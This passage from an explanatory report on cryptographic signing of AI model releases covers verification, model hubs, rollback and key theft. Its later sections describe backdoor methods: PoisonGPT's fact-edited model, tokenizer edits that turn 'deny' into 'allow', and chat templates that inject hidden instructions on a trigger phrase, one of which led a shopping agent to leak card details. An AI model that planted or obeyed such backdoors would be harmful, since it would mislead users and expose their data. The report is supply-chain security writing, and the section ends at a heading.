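5. It reads the hashing method and the excluded paths from the statement, and hashes the files on disk in the same way.
6. It compares the new list with the signed one and accepts the model only if both contain the same paths with the same digests.

Li puts the root-digest check last, which does not affect the outcome. Hashing, the slow part, comes after the signature check, so a forged signature file fails within moments even for a huge model. For the same reason, a consumer who accidentally changes the signature file gets a signature error and learns nothing about the model.

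Suppose the consumer has the genuine signature for `demo-model`, and something differs on disk:

| What differs | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of `model.safetensors` has flipped | A different digest for that file | Fails |
| `config.json` is gone | A signed path with no file | Fails |
| A fourth file, `notes.txt`, has appeared | A file with no signed path | Fails |
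| The same, but the consumer ignores unsigned files | No difference | Passes |
| The consumer ignores `notes.txt` by name | No difference | Passes |
| The consumer ignores `config.json` | A signed path with no file | Fails |

In the last case, `config.json` is intact, but the program skips it and treats it as missing. Consumers can therefore use the ignore option only for files that the producer never signed.

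When Red Hat's staff deleted `config.json` from a signed model, the library reported only "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, it also reports the cause. For the flipped byte, it identifies the damaged file but cannot locate the damage within that file. A manifest of shards would narrow the search to one gigabyte.

The option to ignore unsigned files also dates from version 1.1.0. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signed folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, advises against using this option in production without a documented reason. An added file can do harm if the software loads it.

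A mismatch can occur without an attack. Git can leave a short text file in place of each large tensor file, and the text file's digest will not match. IBM asks users to make sure git has fetched the real tensor files before they run the check.

The verifier had a serious bug in version 1.0. After a failed check, the command-line program could also print that verification had passed and exit with the success code. A deployment script that relied on this exit code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

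Some hubs offer the same weights as safetensors and as pickle. CoSAI writes that a manifest lets consumers verify just the files they use, but it also writes in the same paper that a signature is valid only if all components match. The library follows this stricter rule, so someone who downloads only the safetensors copy will see an error about the missing pickle files. A program could check selected files against the signed manifest, but the user would then not know whether the release is complete.

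### Why the signature has its own file

CoSAI rejects adding a signature field to each model format because developers would have to adapt a growing number of formats, whereas a detached signature works the same way for all of them. A detached signature also suits releases of several files, since it would be odd to put the signature that protects `tokenizer.json` inside `model.safetensors`. Python's package index made the same choice for signed records about software packages. *PEP 740*, the proposal behind it, lists as one reason that the package formats don't have to change.

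However, a separate signature file is easy to lose. An attacker who alters a model can delete its signature and hope the consumer assumes the model was never signed. To guard against this, the consumer has to know which producers sign their models and refuse any that arrive from them without a signature.

The designers also had to choose a format for each layer. CoSAI compares these:

| Alternative | What it is | CoSAI's objection |
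|---|---|---|
| SPDX | An international standard for listing software components | More functions than a signature needs |
| C2PA | A format for recording the origin of images and other media | The same |
| OCI image specification | The format of container images, which package software for servers | The same |
| COSE | A signature format based on CBOR, a binary relative of JSON | Complex to implement, especially for systems that don't use CBOR |
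| PKCS#7 | An older, feature-rich format for signed data | Large signatures and slower processing |

SPDX, C2PA and OCI could have held the manifest in place of the in-toto statement. COSE and PKCS#7 would have replaced the DSSE envelope.

Most of this is a matter of convenience. The objection to PKCS#7 is weak, because a few extra kilobytes of signature make no difference beside many gigabytes of weights, and hashing takes nearly all the time anyway. CoSAI gives no measurements. Three people who worked on the paper also helped launch OMS: Mihai Maruseac of Google, one of the editors, and two contributors, Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA and Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer. CoSAI concedes that COSE and PKCS#7 suit workflows with stricter security and interoperability requirements.

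The case for COSE has since become stronger. In June 2026 the RFC Editor (2026) published RFC 9943, which describes an architecture for recording signed statements in transparency logs across all kinds of supply chains and lists COSE as a keyword. A company that builds on that architecture may need to translate between the two formats.

### What a signature can claim

An OMS signature makes only one kind of claim. CoSAI distinguishes three, all of which end with the identity of whoever makes them:

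- An integrity claim ties model X to a certain digest.
- A provenance claim describes the process and the inputs that produced model X.
- A property claim gives model X some other attribute, such as a score on a test.

The consumer decides whether to trust the signer's identity, checks the signature, and then believes the claim, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, so the signer cannot later deny making it, but it does not prove that the claim is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the consumer can stop trusting that signer.

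CoSAI arranges these uses in three levels of maturity. At level 1, an organization signs the model as an opaque set of bytes, which is what OMS does today. Level 2 links signatures into a chain: the signature on an adapted model refers to the signature on the model it came from. Level 3 adds detailed records of training and testing, and software that automatically applies the organization's rules to them. The software might, for instance, reject every model trained on a dataset the organization does not trust.

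Producers and consumers at different levels have to work together, and a chain can't be more complete than the earliest producer's records. When a chain is incomplete, CoSAI says systems should fall back to the checks that are still possible, but it doesn't specify how.

The paper overstates the benefits of signing when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. Signing does prevent the hub from passing off altered files as the producer's. But the hub can still pass off an older signed version as the latest one, which is called a rollback attack, because an OMS statement has no version number or expiry date. The model name in the statement doesn't help, since it is just the name of the folder. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add the model version, among other details.

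### Adding attestations later

Claims about a model's provenance and properties often come after its first signature. A producer may add a record of how it built the model, a company's security team may add the result of its review, and a quality team may add test scores. In OMS, each of these is an attestation with its own in-toto statement and bundle. In issue 587 on the project's tracker, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean proposes that all of these attestations use the model's root digest as their subject.

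These attestations are also files, and people want to store them next to the model. Ralph Bean, who opened the issue, prefers a single file, `model.sigstore.jsonl`, with one bundle per line and new bundles added at the end. If the producer's signature covers this file, adding a line will change its digest, and the check on the whole model will fail even though the weights haven't changed.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations* (issue 586), Bean (ralphbean) proposes leaving attestations out of the model's signature. Each attestation has its own signature, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. But somebody can delete one, and consumers could not tell from the OMS signature that the release once included, say, an unfavourable test result. Bean replies that consumers can require certain attestations from certain signers and reject a model that lacks them. This works for attestations that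 consumers know to expect, but not for an unfavourable one they have never heard of.

Covering the attestations with the first signature would cause another problem. A company that copies a model into its own store may want to keep only some of the attestations, but dropping any of them would invalidate the signature.

Strict verification fails on any file that is missing from the manifest, so adding a separate attestation file such as `model.spdx.sigstore.json` would break the check just as `notes.txt` did, although Bean writes in issue 586 that only the shared file causes trouble. In *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, Bean (2025) proposed in December that the library skip both the shared file and separate attestation files by default, recognising them by name, for example by the ending `.sig` or `.sigstore.json`. An attacker could then put anything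 in a file with such a name, though this would only matter if a program loaded it as part of the model.

The maintainers have not accepted the change. In April 2026 Bean turned it back into a draft because the group wanted Maruseac to propose a general way to handle exclusions before it added more special cases.

CoSAI suggests adding fields to the OMS statement, for example for a model card, a document that describes a model and its limits. Bean opposes adding anything that a separate attestation can express better. Separate attestations also let different people sign at different times. A producer can already bind a model card to the weights by including it among the signed files.

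Registries for container images avoid the problem of file layout. Bean recommends uploading the model as one item and each attestation as a separate item that refers to it, so that adding an attestation does not change the model's digest. securesign's modified copy of the library already works this way. Its description, *Model Transparency*, explains how to sign a model in such a registry and attach the signature there. The consumer can then download the files and check them against the signed image.

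## Signed releases in practice: NVIDIA, IBM and the model hubs

Few producers use the OMS format yet. NVIDIA and IBM, which both contributed to it, publish signatures that anyone can check. Other leading developers of publicly downloadable models, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, do not appear to have announced anything similar.

### NVIDIA's catalog

NVIDIA runs its own hub, the NGC Catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it has published there since March 2025, shortly before the signing library reached version 1.0. In a white paper, however, NVIDIA writes only that it has started signing models and that complete coverage is an "eventual goal". The catalog shows a "Signed" badge on a model's page, and its command-line tool lists which models have a signed version.

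The badge refers to NVIDIA's signature, even on other companies' models. NVIDIA's example is a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy of Llama, but not that the copy matches what Meta released. The consumer would need a signature from Meta to check that.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. CoSAI also sees value in a second attestation at publication.

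To check a model, the consumer downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the model-signing library. All three come from NGC, so an intruder with full control of the catalog could replace them together. A consumer can reduce this risk by keeping the certificate from an earlier download and asking NVIDIA about any change.

NVIDIA also sells NIM, which packages models in containers with the software that runs them. A NIM container automatically compares the files it downloads with stored checksums, but does not check the model's signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to check the signature by hand. The user finds the 64-character code of the model profile in use and looks it up in a file inside the container to learn which catalog version the profile came from. The user then downloads that version, with its signature and certificate, and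 runs the check. This verifies a second copy of the model, so the user still has to compare that copy with the files the container is using.

### IBM's Granite models

IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore. It publishes a command for checking them, shown here with the options in a different order:

```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider https://sigstore.verify.ibm.com/oauth2 \
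  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes --ignore-paths .git
```

The consumer has to know in advance both the signer's identity, which is the account IBM signs with, and the identity provider, which is the login service that confirms who is using the account. Both are necessary because two login services could issue tokens for the same email address, and the consumer should accept only tokens from the one IBM uses.

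The identity has to match exactly. IBM writes the address with capital letters in the command but not in the text above it, so copying the command is safest. Both values appear on IBM's own website, so someone who took over the model's repository could replace the weights and the signature file, but not the identity that a careful consumer expects.

IBM calls model signing an experimental feature and warns of breaking changes. If IBM starts signing with a different account, consumers' saved verification commands will fail even on genuine models, and they will have to ask IBM whether the signer or the model has changed.

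Red Hat, which IBM owns, offers another way to verify Granite models. It tells users to download its public keys from its customer portal and check the signatures with its signing product.

### Hugging Face and Kaggle

Hugging Face has several features that provide some of the protection of model signing. Its command-line tool can compare local files with the checksums on the hub. This detects a damaged download, but not a file that an intruder has replaced on the hub, because the checksums are stored there too.

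Each model on the site is a git repository, and every saved version, or commit, has a hash that depends on the contents of all the files. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains how to download the version with a particular commit hash. Always requesting the same hash, called pinning, keeps a consumer from receiving a later version by accident and protects against changes by the repository's owner. It protects less against an intruder at the hub, because a consumer who doesn't recompute the hash relies on the hub to send the files that belong to it.

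Producers can also sign their commits with GPG, an older signing program. This is useful because git lets anyone put any name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site marks a commit as "Verified" if its signature matches a key the producer has added to their account, marks it as "Unverified" if the signature can't be confirmed, and shows nothing if the commit is unsigned. The signature indirectly covers the weights, because the commit depends on their digests.

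The badge is only as secure as the account, since anyone who takes over the account can probably add a new key. The badge has also been hard to check independently. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asks where to find other users' public keys, because checking commits with git gives different results from the website. Hugging Face replies that it has no feature for this and no date for adding one.

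In June 2026 Hugging Face began letting automated build systems publish models without a stored access token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This removes a secret that attackers often steal. But the new method only proves the build system's identity to the hub, and people who download the model still have no signature to check.

Hugging Face does not appear to have built-in support for OMS. The security section of the documentation menu on its *Malware Scanning* page lists signed commits, two-factor login and several scanners, but no model signatures. Producers can still upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, and consumers can check it with the separate library.

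Google has tried a more automatic approach with its hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which producers upload models as usual and the hub signs them in the background. Kaggle acts as the login provider, gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore in the uploader's name, and stores the signature next to the model. It then checks the signature and displays the result. Users can also download the signature and check it on their own machines.

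OpenSSF writes that it "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but the same article calls the work an experiment. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) also describes it as a prototype.

The Kaggle design is convenient, but a hub that both confirms users' identities and signs for them could sign an altered model in any user's name, and only someone watching the public log would notice. The design protects files after signing and makes it harder to impersonate another account, but unlike IBM's signature, it does not protect consumers from a dishonest hub.

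### Checking a model before it runs

Signing protects a model only if somebody checks the signature before running it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach the servers that run them. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, starts programs in pods, which are sets of one or more containers that share storage. Many companies configure it to reject a pod if its container images lack an approved signature.

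This check usually doesn't cover the model. In KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, a program called the storage initializer normally downloads the weights after Kubernetes has approved the pod. Even if an earlier check looked up the model's address, the files there could change before the download.

Kliukovkin compares four ways of delivering a model. Two of them treat the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can check in advance and keep on the machine for the next pod. The times are from the start of the pod to its first prediction, with a model of 140 gigabytes:

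| Delivery method | Can Kubernetes check the reference in advance? | First start on a machine | Later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model image attached as a storage volume | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Model image run as an extra container | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Model image downloaded by the storage initializer | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Plain files downloaded by the storage initializer | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

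The first start takes longer with a container image because the system writes the data to disk twice, once while downloading it and again while unpacking it. Later starts are much faster because the model is already on disk. Checking image signatures on a model attached as a volume still requires custom configuration because existing tools do not look for models in volumes by default.

Kliukovkin also measured how much time hashing adds to a download, using a cloud server with 8 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The test files were mostly random data, and their sizes matched models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Downloading the largest took 2,220.4 seconds without hashing and 2,219.8 seconds with SHA-256 hashing during the download, so the hashing added no measurable time. Hashing the file in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 3,406.8 seconds, an increase of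 53.4%. For the 14-gigabyte file, the separate pass added only 7%, because much of the file was still in memory and the server did not have to read it all from disk again.

The conclusion that hashing during the download adds no time depends on slow storage. The server received the 140 gigabytes at about 63 megabytes per second, far slower than one processor core can compute SHA-256. On a much faster system, hashing could become the bottleneck. The test also left out the signature check, which takes only milliseconds. The model-signing library reads files already on disk, so its users currently have to wait for a separate hashing pass.

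Kliukovkin found that users still have to check signatures manually when KServe downloads a model, even though producers such as NVIDIA have started signing their models. He has proposed that the storage initializer do this automatically. In "enforce" mode, the pod would not start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashed, so an attacker could not bypass the check by deleting the signature. In "warn" mode, the pod would start anyway and the problem would be reported, which helps companies that are introducing signatures but does not stop an attack.

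The proposal was still under review when Kliukovkin wrote the paper. He is an independent researcher who built two of the delivery methods, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he has published his data and test programs.

One tool already automates part of this work. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model-validation-operator, which works as follows:

1. An administrator creates a record of where the model and signature are, and which signer and login provider to expect.
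2. Someone adds a label to each pod that needs a checked model.
3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a container that runs before the main program.
4. This container runs the model-signing check. The main program starts only if the check succeeds.

A pod without the label starts unchecked, and no error appears if someone forgot to add it. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software, and the version it presents supports only one such record per namespace (a subdivision of a Kubernetes system).

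Kliukovkin adds that the operator checks only files that are already in a pod's storage and does not account for how KServe downloads them. With both the operator and his own proposal, another container in the same pod might be able to change the files after the check. The operator has an experimental mode that repeats the check while the pod runs.

### Can signing remove the risk of a malicious hub?

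CoSAI's claim that signing eliminates this risk assumes that consumers check signatures and know whose signature to expect. CoSAI does tell consumers to check the signer's identity against their own rules before they check the files. The table compares a consumer that accepts any valid signature, one that requires a particular signer, and one that requires the digest of a release it has already examined.

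| What the consumer receives | Any valid signature | Expected signer | Expected digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that the hub altered and signed with its own key | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A model from an account with a similar name | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A model from the new owner of an abandoned account | Accepts | Rejects, unless the new owner can also sign as the old one | Rejects |
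| An old release with a known flaw | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A different model from the same producer | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A model signed with a stolen key | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The third consumer is the safest but has to examine every new release and record its digest.

In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin showed how an attacker can exploit similar names. They used ROME, a method that changes a single fact in a model, to edit GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they revealed what they had done.

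The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence for Huynh and Hardouin's claim that ordinary tests can hardly detect such edits, since a test about toxic language is unlikely to reveal a false statement about the Moon. They also had a commercial interest in the claim, because they were planning a tool for proving where models come from. But they are right that nobody can test every fact in a model.

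In this case the attacker used their own account and did not compromise the hub. They could have signed the model as EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. A consumer who expected EleutherAI's identity would have rejected it, but one who copied the identity from the fake model's page would have accepted it. CoSAI suggests that a company can prevent others from passing off models as its own by signing all its releases. This works only if consumers know that the company signs everything and check for its signature.

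An account's name can also pass to a new owner. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that requested the model by that name would download the new version.

Moving a model to another account could also expose its users to attack. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. But if the producer deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs get the attacker's model. Users may not notice the change, because the model was available throughout.

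The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each service, they found a listed model whose author had deleted their account. The researchers then registered the account name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, the environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They later removed the malicious code.

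They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose author names anyone could register, and found some models of this kind on Kaggle. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 advises developers to request a specific commit hash and to keep their own copies of important models. An attacker who registers the name cannot feasibly create a different model with the same commit hash, so a request for that hash would fail instead of fetching the attacker's files.

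A signature protects against this attack if the signer's identity does not depend on the account name. For example, the new owner of an abandoned account could not log in to IBM's login service. But a hub that signs for its users, as in the Kaggle prototype, must never give the old producer's signing identity to a new account holder. Email addresses have a similar weakness, because someone can buy a company's expired web domain and receive mail at its old addresses.

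*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that hubs and other software registries sign every package they distribute, in addition to the publisher's signature. Consumers would record which registry's key they accept for each group of package names, and their software would reject packages in that group from any other registry. This helps when an attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as one in a company's private registry. It does not help with misspelled names, which McCann leaves out of scope, or with a stolen key.

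### Stolen keys and revocation

A signature is also misleading if an attacker can sign as the producer, or get the producer to sign something harmful. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers put malicious code into the company's build process, and the company signed the result with its own key. CoSAI incorrectly cites this as an example of a leaked key. Pearcy describes it more accurately and explains that the valid signature helped the malicious software go undetected for months. McCann mentions the 2024 backdoor in the compression software xz-utils, where the attack worked by manipulating the people entitled to sign.

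When a producer discovers that its signing key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key, which means telling consumers to stop trusting it. A bare key cannot be revoked automatically, so each consumer has to remove it from their settings. A certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but consumers' software has to check the list. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying a model do not include that check.

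Revoking a long-lived key also affects genuine releases. If the producer signed fifty models before the key was stolen, consumers who reject the key will reject all fifty. They could keep accepting the older signatures only with reliable evidence of when the producer made them. A thief can put any date in a signature, so that evidence has to come from an independent source, such as a transparency log. Otherwise the producer has to sign the old models again with a new key.

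McCann's design includes a list of each registry's past keys and when each was valid. Consumers compare the date the registry accepted a package with these periods. Registries can therefore change keys routinely without invalidating old packages, but McCann assumes that nobody has stolen a key.

Sigstore uses short-lived certificates instead of long-lived keys, but a certificate's expiry does not invalidate the signatures made with it. If a thief uses a producer's account for five minutes and signs one malicious model, that signature will still pass the check years later, because the log shows that it was made in the producer's name while the certificate was valid. The producer has to announce which signature is fraudulent, and consumers have to block that model or log entry.

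### Old versions with valid signatures

A replay, or rollback, attack needs no stolen key. If a producer finds that a model reveals private data from its training set and publishes a corrected version, a malicious hub can keep serving the original version. Kliukovkin points out that the hub can also substitute a different model by the same signer. A consumer who checks only for IBM's Granite identity, for example, would accept any Granite model that IBM has signed with it.

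Kliukovkin wants the consumer's rules to include the expected model name and, where available, its version. OMS statements do not yet record either reliably. He leaves open how consumers can tell whether a release is still current. NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions include nothing like The Update Framework's short-lived statements.

For now, the practical defence is to record the digest of an approved release, which excludes both older versions and other models. The consumer still needs to learn about corrections from a source outside the hub, such as the producer's website.

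### When signature algorithms weaken

Anyone who can compute a producer's private key from its public key can forge the producer's signatures, however well the private key is guarded. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large quantum computer do this for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of algorithms behind most signatures today.

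Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first two standards for post-quantum signatures. The attack on HAWK showed that a post-quantum design can still have weaknesses that ordinary computers can exploit.

Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing library, which IBM tells consumers to install, signs with elliptic-curve cryptography, so an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge its signatures.

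That version of the library has no post-quantum option. CoSAI's 2025 paper advises organizations to design signing systems that can adapt to advances in cryptography, but does not mention post-quantum signatures.

If elliptic-curve signatures were broken, Sigstore's practice of discarding private keys would offer less protection than it seems to. An attacker could compute the discarded keys from the public keys, which remain in the certificates. The attacker would also need a log entry from the few minutes when the certificate was valid, but could forge one because the log signs its entries with elliptic-curve cryptography too.

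Producers can prepare by re-signing their existing models with a post-quantum algorithm while the old signatures are still reliable. This does not change the weights, because OMS keeps signatures in separate files. ML-DSA, one of the US standards, produces 3,309-byte signatures at its middle security level, compared with about 70 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the difference is negligible for a model of many gigabytes. The new signature file should stay outside the model's folder, because the strict check rejects any file not on the signed list.

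Consumers also have to get the producer's new public key before the old algorithm fails, because after that a forger could announce a false one. Their software must then stop accepting the old signatures. If it still accepts either kind, an attacker can replace the post-quantum signature with a forged elliptic-curve one.

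## Templates, settings and code left outside the signature

A consumer who checks for the expected signer also needs to know which files the signature covers. OMS covers a model's whole folder except paths the producer excludes, but some companies sign only the weights or the container image. The files they leave out can change what the model does even when every weight file passes the check.

### What a release contains besides weights

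| Part | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as `config.json` | Give the model's dimensions and default options, and sometimes name code to load | Change how the model picks its words, or make the software fetch an attacker's code |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers for the model, and the model's numbers back into text | Make the model read or write different words |
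| Chat template | Arranges a conversation as a single text | Add instructions that the user never sees |
| Python code | Defines parts of unusual models | Run any command on the user's machine |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the main ones | Change the model's behaviour without touching the main weights |
| README | Describes the model and gives example code | Lead users to copy unsafe commands |

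*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists most of these parts among the supply-chain risks of open models.

An attacker can change the instructions a model receives by editing one number in its tokenizer file. The file pairs each word or word fragment with a number, and the model learned its weights from those numbers. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* uses the example "deny all unauthorized users". In the tokenizer that NVIDIA's security testers used, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker changes the number for "deny" to 3499, the model receives an instruction to allow all unauthorized users, but a log that records only text would still show "deny".

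In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) instead changed the text that the model's output numbers turn into. Editing one string in the tokenizer of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replaced a harmless command with one that deletes a file. People who adapt a model usually keep its tokenizer, so the change would carry over to their versions too. Divyanshu works for HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, and recommends signing the entire model package.

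Malicious settings files exist but seem to be rare. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) reports that simple rules flagged tens of thousands of Hugging Face repositories, while a more careful tool run on 1,000 samples found two malicious files.

### What a chat template does

A language model continues text and has no built-in structure for conversations, so during training its producer marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model performs badly if these markers are missing or wrong. A chat template is a small program that adds them every time someone uses the model. Most templates are written in a language called Jinja2.

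Suppose a company gives its model the standing instruction "Answer in one sentence", and a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" The template puts the instruction between markers that open and close the system's turn, then puts the question between markers that open and close the user's turn. The text ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model writes its answer from there.

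Templates often contain conditions, such as one that describes tools only when some are available. An attacker can add a condition that inserts a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. For any other message, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 open models without changing the weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy fell from 90% with the original template and no phrase to 15% with the altered template and the phrase. The altered template or the phrase alone made almost no difference. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible.

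In another test, a model with an altered template used a web browser to shop in a mock store. In all four trials that reached the checkout, it sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security, but *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, describes the same kind of attack and reports tests on six open and three closed models.

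Unlike weights, a template is text that people can read. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a model's template with the producer's original. The tool would expose their own attack, but they consider it impractical at scale because it also flags every template that a company has legitimately customized. A scanner could instead look for the typical pattern of a hidden instruction, though a skilled attacker could disguise the instruction.

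### Code that comes with the model

Some models have unusual designs that need their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads this code from the model's repository and runs it if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code runs with all of the user's permissions, as code in a malicious pickle would. DeepSeek-R1's weights, for example, are in safetensors files, but its repository also contains a Python file that defines the model's settings. Neither the safetensors format nor a signature that covers only the weights protects against malicious code in the repository.

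In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They scanned this code and found many careless practices but no clear evidence of malware. None of the five hubs they studied fully isolates such code from the rest of the user's machine.

Siddiq and colleagues also read hundreds of developers' discussions. Many users wrongly believed that the option only lets the software read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a version of the repository, a practice the researchers recommend.

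Leaving the option off has not always been enough. According to VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, Pluto Security found that a settings file alone could make Transformers run an attacker's code without the expected warning. The flaw affected users who had installed an optional package called kernels, and Transformers 5.3.0 fixed it in March 2026. Because the settings file only pointed to the code, a signature on the file could show that the pointer was unchanged, but not that the code was.

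CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a milder problem in which Transformers saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for the user's consent. Hugging Face replied, in a statement CERT/CC published, that the code still could not run without consent. The company fixed the fault in version 5.17.0, in September 2026.

### An attack split between two files

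*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what happens when a company verifies a model's weights but not the files around them. It studies small applications of the kind developers copy from public repositories. Each has a wrapper script that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and a metadata file with settings for the script.

The researchers altered both files so that the wrapper changes the model's answer only if the two match. Someone who inspects either file alone sees little that looks suspicious. In the main tests the change was harmless, such as a visible banner above the answer. The table shows how often the change took effect across 15 open and closed models:

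| Defence | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Scanner that reads the metadata file | 71–80% |
| Scanner that reads the wrapper | 69–78% |
| Filter on the model's input and output | 66–76% |
| Signature on some files, but not the wrapper or metadata | 73–82% |
| Signature on the whole release | Not measured |

The figures for partial signing are hard to interpret. Checking a signature on the weights does not affect the wrapper, so it should not reduce the success rate. The paper attributes rates below 100% to differences in how applications display, parse and filter answers, but this does not explain why a signature check would lower the success rate. For 14 of the 15 models, the figure for partial signing is also exactly two percentage points higher than the figure for the metadata scanner, which would be unlikely if the two were measured separately.

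Using 15 models adds little evidence, because the wrapper acts after the model has answered. A real attacker would also have to get a secret value onto the machine that runs the application, since neither file contains it. But whatever the exact rates, if nobody checks the wrapper, whoever wrote it can change what users see, even when the signature on the weights is valid.

Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole release, and checking it when the application runs, prevents the attack "by construction". They did not measure this, but the argument holds when an outsider alters someone else's signed release. However, the attacker they describe is a developer who republishes a model with altered files and could sign those files too, so the consumer still has to require the original producer's signature.

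The researchers built a check for applications whose wrapper may change after release. It compares a digest of the running wrapper with a trusted one. Before hashing, it removes comments and the spaces at the start of each line. In Python, those spaces determine which lines belong to a condition, so two scripts that behave differently can have the same digest. Hashing the exact bytes would avoid this. The researchers acknowledge that the check is useless if the trusted digest comes from a malicious wrapper.

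### Keeping a signature up to date

Arif and colleagues write that whole-release signing is rare on open hubs because people treat templates and settings as code to adapt. Companies add their own instructions or safety rules to templates. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, safety rules in both the template and the standing instruction raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests by 12.5% on average. Producers also correct templates after release, and a README changes whenever someone adds a test score or fixes a typo.

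Under strict OMS verification, any of these edits makes the whole model fail. A producer can avoid false alarms by excluding the files that people edit most, but an attacker can then edit those files undetected. Excluding even a README is risky, because users copy example code from it, sometimes with `trust_remote_code` already on.

There are three main ways to handle edits:

| Remedy | After an edit to the template | Main weakness |
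|---|---|---|
| A separate signature for each part | The producer signs only the template again | An attacker can combine parts of different releases |
| A new signature on the whole release for every revision | The producer signs a new list of files | Even a corrected typo needs a signature, and old revisions stay valid |
| A rule naming the files that a signature must cover | The producer signs again only if the rule covers the edited file | The rule has to keep up with the loading software |

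CoSAI opposes separate signatures because the parts can become mismatched and consumers have to run several checks. It recommends a new signature after every deliberate modification. The manifest lists each file separately, so the digests of unchanged weights stay the same, which reduces the work of signing again.

A company that edits a template for its own use can't sign the result as the original producer. It can keep its template in a separate file and sign that file itself, since many programs that run models accept a template from outside the producer's folder. That folder stays unchanged, so it still passes the signature check.

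Consumers can also set rules that go beyond the signature. CoSAI gives the example of a company that rejects pickle files even from a trusted signer. It also suggests that hubs could refuse uploads containing files not listed in the manifest. But a rule that names specific files can become outdated. The Transformers library can read a chat template from either the tokenizer's settings or a separate file, so a rule that names only one would miss a template stored in the other.

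A safer rule requires the signature to cover every file the loading software reads and lets the producer exclude only documentation. If the producer also signs each new revision, this protects every template, settings file and code file in the release, and editing a README doesn't cause verification failures. The signature doesn't cover example code in the README, so users should read that code before running it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the tokenizer again at run time.

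### A signed model can still contain a backdoor

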